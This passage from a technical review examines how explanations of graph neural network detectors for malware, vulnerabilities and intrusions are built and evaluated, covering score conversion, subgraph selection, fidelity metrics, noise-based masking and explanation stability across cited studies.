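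Converted scores can also make an unused edge look important. Suppose a malware detector relies on the instructions in two blocks and ignores the jump between them. If the blocks score 0.9 and 0.8, taking their harmonic mean still gives the jump a score of about 0.85.

### From a ranking to a subgraph

*GStarX* (2022) explains that a graph has too many subgraphs to test them all, so methods often find important nodes or edges first and build a subgraph from them. These methods also have to decide where to cut off their ranking of nodes or edges. The power-grid benchmark *PowerGraph* (2024) describes three options from the GraphFramEx evaluation framework: keep a fixed share of the edges, keep those above a threshold, or keep the top k.

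*EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of building the subgraph. A *node-induced* subgraph contains the selected nodes and every edge between them, while an *edge-induced* subgraph contains the selected edges and the nodes at their ends.

Selecting nodes can leave out all the relations. The two top-ranked nodes in the example detector, W and F, have no edge between them, so the subgraph is two isolated nodes. Adding S brings in the spawn and the read, but also the pipe. Similarly, if three nodes form a triangle, selecting all three always returns the whole triangle, even if the detector uses only two of its edges. Selecting edges can produce seven connected subgraphs of a triangle (three single edges, three pairs of edges and the whole triangle), but selecting nodes can produce only four of them.

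Lu and colleagues prove that edge-induced explanations are always at least as "intuitive" as node-induced ones. They define intuitiveness as the share of an explanation's connected pieces that contain an edge. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because every connected piece of an edge-induced subgraph contains an edge. But an edge-induced subgraph can never show an isolated node, even when that node is the right answer, as in the earlier example of a detector that rejects graphs containing one.

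The right size also varies between graphs. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for nitro groups in molecules. Nitrobenzene has one such group and p-dinitrobenzene has two, so no fixed number of edges suits both. Their method, EiG-Search, ranks the edges once and then tries every cut-off. It keeps the one with the largest value of

f(selected edges) − f(remaining edges)

where f is the probability of the original label. The example detector has no probabilities, but its score can take their place:

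| Selected edges | f(selected) | f(remaining) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| spawn | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| spawn, read | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| spawn, read, receive from N1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| spawn, read, both receives | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| all five edges | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The smallest selection with the best value contains every edge except the pipe, and those edges are exactly the evidence the detector uses. A fixed size of two would have returned a subgraph that doesn't trigger the alarm. But the search depends on the ranking. Deletion scores tie the pipe with the receive edges, and if the pipe came third, only the full graph would reach a difference of 2.

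Vulnerability researchers often also need to convert a subgraph to lines of code. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) marks each statement as inside or outside the explanation, then compares those inside with the statements that programmers deleted or changed to fix the bug. If an explanation covers lines 3, 5 and 9 and the fix changed only line 5, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. This conversion discards the edges, so an explanation gets the same score whether or not it connects the lines correctly. If a fix only adds lines, such as a missing length check, there are no deleted or changed statements to compare against.

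### Twelve methods on three vulnerability detectors

Ganz and colleagues needed conversions in both directions for an early comparison of explainers on code graphs. They tested nine general-purpose methods and three designed for graphs: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, which scores walks. To compare all twelve, they assigned edge and walk scores to the adjacent nodes. The paper does not specify whether a node with several scored edges gets their sum or their mean. This choice could affect whether well-connected nodes rank first.

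The three detectors were Devign, trained on C code from FFmpeg and QEMU (56% accuracy); ReVeal, trained on bugs in Chromium and Debian (85%); and BGNN4VD, trained on open-source Java projects (88%). Devign did little better than guessing on its balanced data, so its explanations can't reveal much.

For each method, Ganz and colleagues removed between 1% and 75% of the top-ranked nodes and measured how much the detector's performance fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for some of the methods. A higher value means the method found more influential nodes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 copies of the input with random noise added.

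| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

No method did well on all three detectors. On ReVeal, eleven of the twelve methods did worse than random scores. The exception, CAM, was one of three methods that did worse than random on the Java data. A method can do worse than random if it concentrates on nodes the detector doesn't need, because removing them leaves the real evidence in place, while random removal damages every part of the graph.

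Ganz and colleagues then asked which types of edge mattered. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already score edges. For the other methods, the team computed edge scores from the node scores using the harmonic mean. They counted the edge types among each method's top 10% of edges. On the Java data, SmoothGrad's top edges were all syntax edges, for both vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer, which had been much worse at finding influential nodes, gave far more weight to data-flow edges, which show where a program uses a value.

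They expected explanations of a working detector to favour data flow, since syntax alone reveals few kinds of vulnerability. One possibility they raise is that the detectors had learned accidental patterns in the data instead of vulnerabilities. If so, SmoothGrad's syntax edges would accurately describe a poor detector, and PGExplainer's more sensible edges would be misleading.

The conversion itself could also explain this result. Syntax edges form a tree, so if 20 high-scoring nodes form a connected part of it, they share 19 syntax edges and perhaps only two or three data-flow edges. The harmonic mean gives all of these edges high scores, so most high-scoring edges are syntax edges regardless of which type the detector used. Deleting one type of edge at a time and rerunning the detector would be a more direct test.

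Many of the methods also gave their highest scores to the root of the syntax tree, which represents a whole function or file and so does little to locate the bug. When Ganz and colleagues removed the root nodes, accuracy fell by only 8% on the Java data, 5% for ReVeal and 0% for Devign. They took this as a hint that the explanations, not the detectors, focused on the roots. The evidence is clearest for Devign and weakest for the Java detector, whose accuracy was only 38 points above guessing before the roots were removed. Converting edge scores to node scores could raise the scores of roots with many edges, but it can't be the whole cause, because methods that score nodes directly also favored the roots.

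The Java detector correctly flagged a flaw in the chat server Openfire that lets attackers make the server send requests to an address they choose. Ganz and colleagues took SmoothGrad's top 10% of nodes and drew the edges between them. The resulting path traces the `host` parameter from the incoming request to the function that fetches an image, and ends at a condition where a programmer would expect a check on the input. An analyst could follow this path easily, but it is not evidence that the detector followed the flow of data, because SmoothGrad selected only the nodes.

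Ganz and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, as their explanations were more concise and favoured more meaningful edges. The study's node results alone would not support that choice.

Nerini and colleagues avoid the problem by testing edge scores and feature scores separately. They remove or replace parts in the order given by an explanation and count how often this lowers the model's output faster than a random order does. Random explanations would get about 0.5 on this test. When the model labelled nodes, GNNExplainer got 0.90 for features but 0.54 for edges. Deconvolution, a gradient method that discards negative signals, got 0.58 for features and 0.84 for edges, so a single result for either method would have hidden the difference between its feature and edge scores.

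### Keeping malware subgraphs in one piece

Shokouhinejad and colleagues studied the step from edge scores to subgraphs in their 2025 work on control-flow graphs. The usual approach, which they call top-edge selection, keeps the k edges with the highest scores. These edges are often scattered, so the subgraph falls into many pieces, whereas the detector was trained mostly on connected graphs. Their alternative, greedy edge-wise composition, grows a single piece:

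1. Select the edge with the highest score, along with its two end nodes.
2. Among the edges that touch a selected node, add the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 until the subgraph has k edges.

Suppose four edges form a chain and have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With k = 2, top-edge selection returns the two strong edges at opposite ends, which total 1.7. The greedy method returns the first two edges, which total 1.0, and reaches the second strong edge only at k = 4. The greedy method could therefore miss half of an attack whose steps are in distant parts of a program, like the two threads of Ldpinch that communicate through a pipe. In the example detector the two methods always agree, because all the edges meet at S.

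The experiment used 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs. Malware makes up 81% of this dataset, although Shokouhinejad and colleagues call it balanced. Their detector, a three-layer GCN, was 94.7% accurate. They explained its predictions with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient methods, then ran the detector on subgraphs that kept between 5% and 95% of the edges.

The greedy method improved every explainer's accuracy. The gain was largest for GNNExplainer, whose accuracy nearly doubled for subgraphs with less than 90% of the edges, but it remained the least accurate, behind PGExplainer and the gradient methods.

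Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, "nearly double" means GNNExplainer's scattered subgraphs gave an accuracy not much above 50%. Always answering "malware" would give about 81% if the test data had the same mix. The detector must therefore have labelled many fragmented pieces of malware as benign. This suggests that part of the gain came from giving the detector connected graphs like those in its training data rather than from finding more important edges. Testing the detector on connected subgraphs grown from randomly scored edges would show how large that part is.

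Shokouhinejad and colleagues also combined two explainers in a method called RankFusion. It replaces each explainer's edge scores with ranks, where a higher number means a more important edge. If an edge's two ranks are close, RankFusion keeps the higher one. Otherwise it uses the rank from whichever explainer is more accurate at the given subgraph size. For example, in a graph of 100 edges where the limit for close ranks is a difference of 10, an edge ranked 95 and 90 gets 95, but an edge ranked 95 and 40 gets the more accurate explainer's rank.

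Combining the two best explainers, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive gradients), gave higher accuracy than either alone at every size, though the improvement over integrated gradients was modest. Ranks make scores on different scales comparable, but they hide how strong the evidence is, because the top edge gets the same rank whether its score is barely above the second edge's or far above every other edge's.

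To test consistency, the study made 20 altered copies of each graph, ten with a few nodes removed and ten with a few edges removed, and kept those that had the same prediction and a similar internal representation. For each explainer, it measured the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity across the copies. With greedy subgraphs, the gap was generally narrow when the test removed the explanation and somewhat wider when it kept only the explanation.

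This measures whether the quality of the explanations is stable, so an explainer could highlight different blocks in every copy and still count as consistent if each selection had the same fidelity. An analyst who reruns the tool would probably care more about whether the blocks stay the same. A later overview, *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025), describes both RankFusion and the greedy method as stable under perturbations, but the original study discusses the stability of the individual explainers and reports only accuracy for RankFusion.

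### Node and edge views of an intrusion

Yang and colleagues convert scores between levels to detect intrusions. They compared MAGIC, which looks for unusual nodes, with Orthrus, which looks for unusual interactions, and found that no malicious node scored high under both.

In a related comparison, for example, MAGIC missed a malicious file in a temporary folder because its surroundings resembled those of ordinary temporary files. Velox, an edge-based system, caught the file through its unusual interactions. Velox missed a network address whose interactions looked ordinary, but MAGIC flagged it for its unusual pattern of connections.

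Yang and colleagues' own detector, ProvFusion, gives each node three scores. One measures how unusual the node's attributes are, and another measures how unusual its connections are. For the third, a model predicts the types of event on each edge, and the node gets the largest prediction error among its edges. Taking the maximum prevents a busy process's many ordinary events from hiding one strange event.

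These scores have different scales, so ProvFusion converts each one to a percentile among harmless nodes. It then applies seven tests to single scores and combinations of them, and flags a node that passes at least four. ProvFusion detected 13 of the 14 attacks in six DARPA datasets with percentiles, but only five with z-scores, which measure the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

On average, ProvFusion correctly flagged 24.8 malicious nodes per dataset with 6.2 false alarms, while Velox correctly flagged 7.2 with 136.5 false alarms. Across all datasets, ProvFusion found only 149 of the 491 malicious nodes. Adding MAGIC's and Velox's scores did much worse than ProvFusion, so combining any node detector with any edge detector isn't enough to produce the gain.

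The comparison of MAGIC and Orthrus shows that node-based and edge-based detection can pick up different information about an attack, but it doesn't show that node and edge explanations of the same detector disagree. The two systems are separate models with different training tasks, and their scores measure how unusual something looks, not how much it contributed to a particular alarm. Testing whether explanations disagree would require taking one alarm from one detector, scoring its nodes and edges separately, and testing both sets of scores on that detector.

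## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Fidelity measures the effect of two operations, removing the explanation from the graph and keeping only the explanation. If P(G) is the probability of the detector's original label on graph G, and E is the explanation, then

Fid+ = P(G) − P(G without E)

Fid− = P(G) − P(E alone)

A high Fid+ means the explanation was necessary, and a low Fid− means it was nearly sufficient. Papers usually report these scores as averages over many graphs.

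The label version replaces each probability with 1 if the detector gives its original label and 0 otherwise. Fid+ is then the share of graphs whose label changes after the removal. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the probability of necessity. Its counterpart, the probability of sufficiency, is the share of graphs for which the detector gives the original label when its input is only the explanation.

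The two versions can disagree. With a threshold of 0.5, the label version scores a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 as 0 and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as 1.

Some papers combine the two operations in one number. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the characterization score, a harmonic mean:

C = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

PROVEX's scores of Fid+ = 0.82 and Fid− = 0.15 give C = 0.83. But C is zero whenever Fid+ is zero, even for a block that is enough to trigger the alarm, if another part of the program would also trigger it. Reporting Fid+ and Fid− as well as C makes such cases visible.

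### Conflicting signs

Papers differ in which measure they call fidelity+ and which they call fidelity−. Proszewska and Siddharth also call fidelity+ "sufficiency", although most papers treat it as a measure of necessity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes fidelity+ by adding the top-ranked parts to an empty input and fidelity− by removing them, which is the reverse of the usual convention.

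Other papers use the same operations but reverse the scale, so that higher is better. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) defines fid− as 1 − |P(G) − P(E alone)|. *GRAFT* (2026), which ranks features over a whole dataset, defines Fid− as the share of its accuracy that a network retains with only the selected features. If keeping only the explanation lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.85, Fid− is 0.10 by the formula above and 0.90 by Verma and colleagues' formula, and both values indicate a good explanation.

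Verma and colleagues also take the absolute value of the change after removal. If removing harmless activity raises the probability of an alarm from 0.6 to 0.9, that activity scores 0.3, the same as evidence whose removal lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3. Parts that count against an alarm can therefore appear necessary to it.

### Equal size and equal parts

Selecting the whole graph usually gives excellent fidelity, because removal leaves nothing and keeping the explanation leaves everything. Papers therefore also report sparsity:

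sparsity = 1 − (selected parts / all parts)

An explanation that keeps three of the example detector's five edges has a sparsity of 0.4. Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their evaluation because it can reward an explanation for omitting critical features. That is a good reason not to treat sparsity as a goal, but explanations still have to be the same size when their fidelity is compared.

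Comparing explanation methods at only one size limit may not be enough, because which method has higher fidelity can depend on the limit. Verma and colleagues compared their method with SubgraphX on BA-2Motif, a synthetic dataset in which a planted shape determines each graph's label. SubgraphX had higher fidelity when explanations were limited to 6 or 8 edges, and their method had higher fidelity when the limit was 10 or 12.

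The removed parts also have to be of the same kind. Deleting ten nodes removes more than deleting ten edges, because deleting a node also deletes all its edges. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out that SubgraphX's sparsity counts nodes, so comparing its explanations with edge masks requires a conversion. Even "one edge" can be ambiguous, because GNN software treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and a test may remove one or both.

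### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues also distinguish deleting an edge from silencing its message. The two have the same effect in networks that sum messages with fixed weights, such as the example detector. Their effects can differ in GCNs and attention networks, where deleting an edge, like deleting a node, also changes the weights of the remaining messages.

Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank edges in two ways, one based on deleting edges and the other on silencing them. They then tested both rankings with both operations on nine datasets. In 9 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that they report for GCNs and attention networks, each ranking scored higher on the test that used the operation it was based on.

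A benchmark can therefore give an explainer a higher score merely because both remove edges in the same way. PyG's version of GNNExplainer, for example, removes an edge by suppressing its messages. When Di Mauro and colleagues changed only the test, GNNExplainer's rankings scored differently in 7 of the 11 combinations.

### Graphs unlike the training data

A more serious objection to both operations is that detectors learn from whole programs and complete logs, but fidelity tests run them on graphs with parts cut out. If a malware detector changes its label to "benign" after ten blocks are removed from a program, those blocks may have carried the evidence, or the detector may label almost any broken program as benign. Illuminati's code detector labels even an empty graph as benign, so removing enough of any vulnerable function will change its label.

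A partial remedy is to compare the effect of removing the explanation with that of removing random parts of the same size, which also damages the graph. If removing the explanation has a much larger effect, the damaged graph's unusual structure is less likely to be the only cause. But removing scattered random edges may damage a graph differently from removing one connected piece.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) showed mathematically that ordinary fidelity can fail to identify good explanations when cutting the graph takes it outside the training distribution. It proposed a measure that removes only a random part of the explanation, or of the rest of the graph, and averages the results over many draws. Removing only a part keeps each test graph closer to the original.

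Gentler removal keeps the graph closer to those the model was trained on, but it almost hides evidence that exists in duplicate. In the example detector, removing the spawn and the read together lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both receive edges. If each edge instead has a 10% chance of removal, the average drop is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the spawn and the read, but only 0.1² = 0.01 for the receive edges, because both have to be removed at once to lower the score.

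Another approach is to train the detector on cut graphs. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, GInX-Eval retrains the model on such graphs, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes it. However, the new model has different weights and may use evidence that the original did not, whereas the analyst wants to know why the original raised the alarm.

### Noise in place of deletion

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to masking itself. A mask value below 1 shrinks a message, and the shrinkage accumulates across layers. To rule out poor explanations as the cause, they masked graphs according to the annotated correct explanations, but the network's internal representations still moved away from those of the original graphs.

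Their alternative replaces a message m partly or wholly with noise:

new message = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here ε is a vector of the same length as m that points in a random direction. The message is intact at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0. Its squared length stays the same on average, so the network receives signals of normal strength.

The table shows how much of the original prediction was lost on two molecular tasks. Lower values mean a smaller loss.

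| Task | Parts kept | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | annotated explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | random selection | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | annotated explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | random selection | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise reduced the loss by an average of 78.8% for the annotated explanations, but by about as much for random selections. On Rings-Max, masking distinguished the annotated explanation from a random selection, while noise did not. A network that hardly reacts to the disturbance is closer to its normal state, but it is also harder to tell from its reaction which explanation is right.

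Noise can also add false evidence. In the example detector, the spawn's message is (1, 0, 0). A random replacement of the same length could be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which adds 0.6 to the count of sensitive reads. The score is then ReLU(0 + 1.6 − 1) + 1 = 1.6, so the alarm still sounds even though the spawn's evidence is gone. Averaging over many draws reduces this problem, but the detector still receives messages that no real log would produce.

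NICE uses the noise both to diagnose masking and to build an explainer. The explainer learns how far to restore each edge's message so that the prediction stays stable across noise draws, then scores the edges with a form of integrated gradients. On eight molecular benchmarks, its top 30% of edges contained 76.7% of the annotated edges on average, against 68.1% for the next best method. This is a clear improvement in recovering the annotated edges, but the network may not have used those edges to make its predictions.

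### Explanations as training material

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid cut graphs altogether. They reason that if an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, a model that concentrates on it should do better on unfamiliar data. Their test has four steps:

1. Sort the graphs by a property such as molecular weight, divide them into quarters, and train a network on one quarter.
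2. Collect an explainer's results and extract one representative pattern from them.
3. Train a new network with an extra penalty that discourages it from responding to nodes outside that pattern.
4. Run both networks on the other quarters and record the percentage change in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. When annotated explanations guided a graph attention network, accuracy improved in all 32 of the main comparisons, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. However, each figure is the best result among the three other quarters, which makes the guidance look more reliable than an average would. In a GIN, a network that sums messages, guidance from the same annotations sometimes lowered accuracy on one of the molecular datasets.

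Explanations from eight automatic explainers helped less than the annotations. On the molecular dataset MUTAG, most improved accuracy but scored well below the annotations. On a synthetic dataset of planted triangles, many scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the second step, which often reduced the explanations to a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had no effect.

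A larger problem is that this score measures whether the features an explanation highlights generalise, rather than whether the detector relied on them. The explanation that traced a false alarm to `printLine` calls correctly described a poor detector, but a new model trained to concentrate on those calls would probably generalise badly, giving the explanation a low score. The score is better suited to finding explanations that can improve the next detector.

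### Agreement with human labels

Comparing explanations with planted shapes or patched lines of code has the same limitation, because it assumes that the model uses the evidence people expect it to use.

Suppose one class of graphs contains a planted house, which is a square with a triangle on top, and the other contains a ring of five nodes. If the graphs have no other triangles, a network can recognise the house by its triangle alone. An explanation that selects the triangle is then complete, but its recall is only 50% because it contains three of the house's six edges. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) warns that a model can find a pattern other than the planted one that separates the classes equally well.

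Planted shapes can also make the two kinds of agreement look more alike than they are. Verma and colleagues varied how much weight their explainer gave fidelity relative to familiar shapes. On BA-2Motif, the two scores rose and fell together because the planted shape determines the label. On MUTAG, where the familiar shapes were twenty chemical groups, higher fidelity came with lower familiarity scores. An explainer that does well on planted shapes may therefore do worse on real data.

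In vulnerability datasets, the labels may be wrong. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2023) found that label errors lowered detectors' F1 scores by 20.7% on average in the worst case. Detectors trained on correct labels can still learn shortcuts, and *Coca* (2024) cautions that explanations of detectors with weak robustness may reveal spurious correlations. A developer deciding whether to trust the detector needs to know about such correlations, but one who only wants to locate the bug would count them as errors.

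Human labels are still useful after an explanation has passed a test on the model. If the explanation differs from the labels, as many of ProvX's selections on OpTC did, the detector may have learned a shortcut, or the labels may be incomplete.

### Six explainers on four vulnerability detectors

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested six explainers on the vulnerability detectors Devign, ReVeal, IVDetect and DeepWukong. They trained the detectors on Big-Vul, a collection of 11,834 vulnerable functions, with their non-vulnerable counterparts, from 348 open-source projects.

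Two measures compare the explanations with the patches. *Accuracy* is the share of explanations that contain at least one line changed by the patch. *Overlap*, which is stricter, is the number of lines shared by the explanation and the correct answer, divided by the number of lines that appear in either. The correct answer includes the lines changed by the patch and later lines affected by the change.

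In the running example, the patch changes the type of a variable on line 11, and the correct answer is lines 11, 13, 14, 15 and 19. GNNExplainer selected seven lines, of which only 11 and 15 are correct, so its overlap is 2/10 = 0.2. All six explainers selected line 11 and therefore got full marks for accuracy. But each selected between 7 and 11 lines of a 22-line function, so including line 11 was not difficult.

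Across the dataset, every explainer scored below 70% on both measures. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network relative to a neutral input, did best, while PGExplainer and SubgraphX did worst. Average agreement between explainers was below 35% for every detector and below 25% for ReVeal.

Hu and colleagues partly blame the detectors, whose precision was below 55%. If vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions were equally common in the test data, always answering "vulnerable" would give an F1 score of 66.7%, higher than any of the four detectors, which scored between 62.4% and 65.3%. The detectors had apparently learned little that distinguishes a bug from its fix, so even a perfect explanation of their behaviour might not have matched the patches. The results are a strong reason not to use these tools to locate bugs, but they cannot show which explainer described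 the detectors best.

*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) also reports that competing explainers highlight different code for the same finding, though it does not repeat the whole experiment. Its reference answer comes from directed fuzzing, which steers automatically generated inputs towards chosen parts of a program. This can show whether the highlighted code is involved in a real flaw, but not whether the detector used that code.

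### Explaining the same decision again

Hu and colleagues also renamed the variables in each function, which changes neither its behaviour nor its flaws. They kept only the cases the detector still classified correctly. Even so, agreement between the old and new explanations was below 61% for every explainer and below 25% for GNNExplainer. After 15 kinds of harmless edits, GNNExplainer's agreement fell below 10%.

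They next retrained each detector with slightly different settings. SubgraphX's explanations were the most stable, with about 80% agreement for three of the detectors, although it had been among the worst at finding the patched code. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation matches the model, because a tool that always highlighted the first line of a function would be perfectly stable. Explanations should also differ if two separately trained detectors rely on different evidence.

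Repeating an explanation on an unchanged detector is a fairer test. PROVEX's masks could vary with their starting values even without changes to the detector, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts of GNNExplainer often disagreed. Verma and colleagues allow for this randomness by treating a difference between two methods as real only if it exceeds three times their combined variation between runs. Their method's lead over SubgraphX on a protein dataset did not meet this threshold.

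Self-explainable GNNs select a subgraph as the explanation before making a prediction. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed each model's explanation back into it to produce a second explanation. The scores changed mainly for edges outside the annotated explanation, while the annotated edges kept nearly the same scores.

This happens because of message passing. The model calculates an edge's score from the representations of its end nodes, which change when the first explanation weakens the surrounding edges. Tai and colleagues propose that important edges have strong evidence of their own, while many others get their scores from their surroundings.

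Their correction lowers the scores of unstable edges. If an edge scores m₁ in the first round and m₂ in the second, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) × m₁)

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an annotated edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while an unimportant one scores 0.85 and then 0.45. With η = 1, their new scores are 0.78 and 0.51, which puts them in the right order.

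This correction improved the ranking of annotated edges in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4% to 6% to the computing time. Fidelity results were mixed. For one attention model, keeping only the corrected explanation changed fewer predictions than keeping only the uncorrected one on one molecular dataset, but more on another. The correction makes explanations match the annotations better but does not always make them match the model better.

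*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to a graph can preserve a prediction but produce a very different explanation. An analyst who sees the same alarm after the graph changes therefore can't assume that the explanation is the same.

Sometimes an explanation should change even though the prediction doesn't. If process S had received data only from N1, the edge from N1 would have a deletion score of 1. Adding the edge from N2 leaves the detector's score at 2 but lowers the deletion score of N1's edge to 0, because the alarm no longer depends on it. A stability test that checks only whether the prediction stayed the same would count this as a fault in the explainer. Rerunning the detector without N1's edge, before and after adding N2's, shows that the explainer is correct both times.
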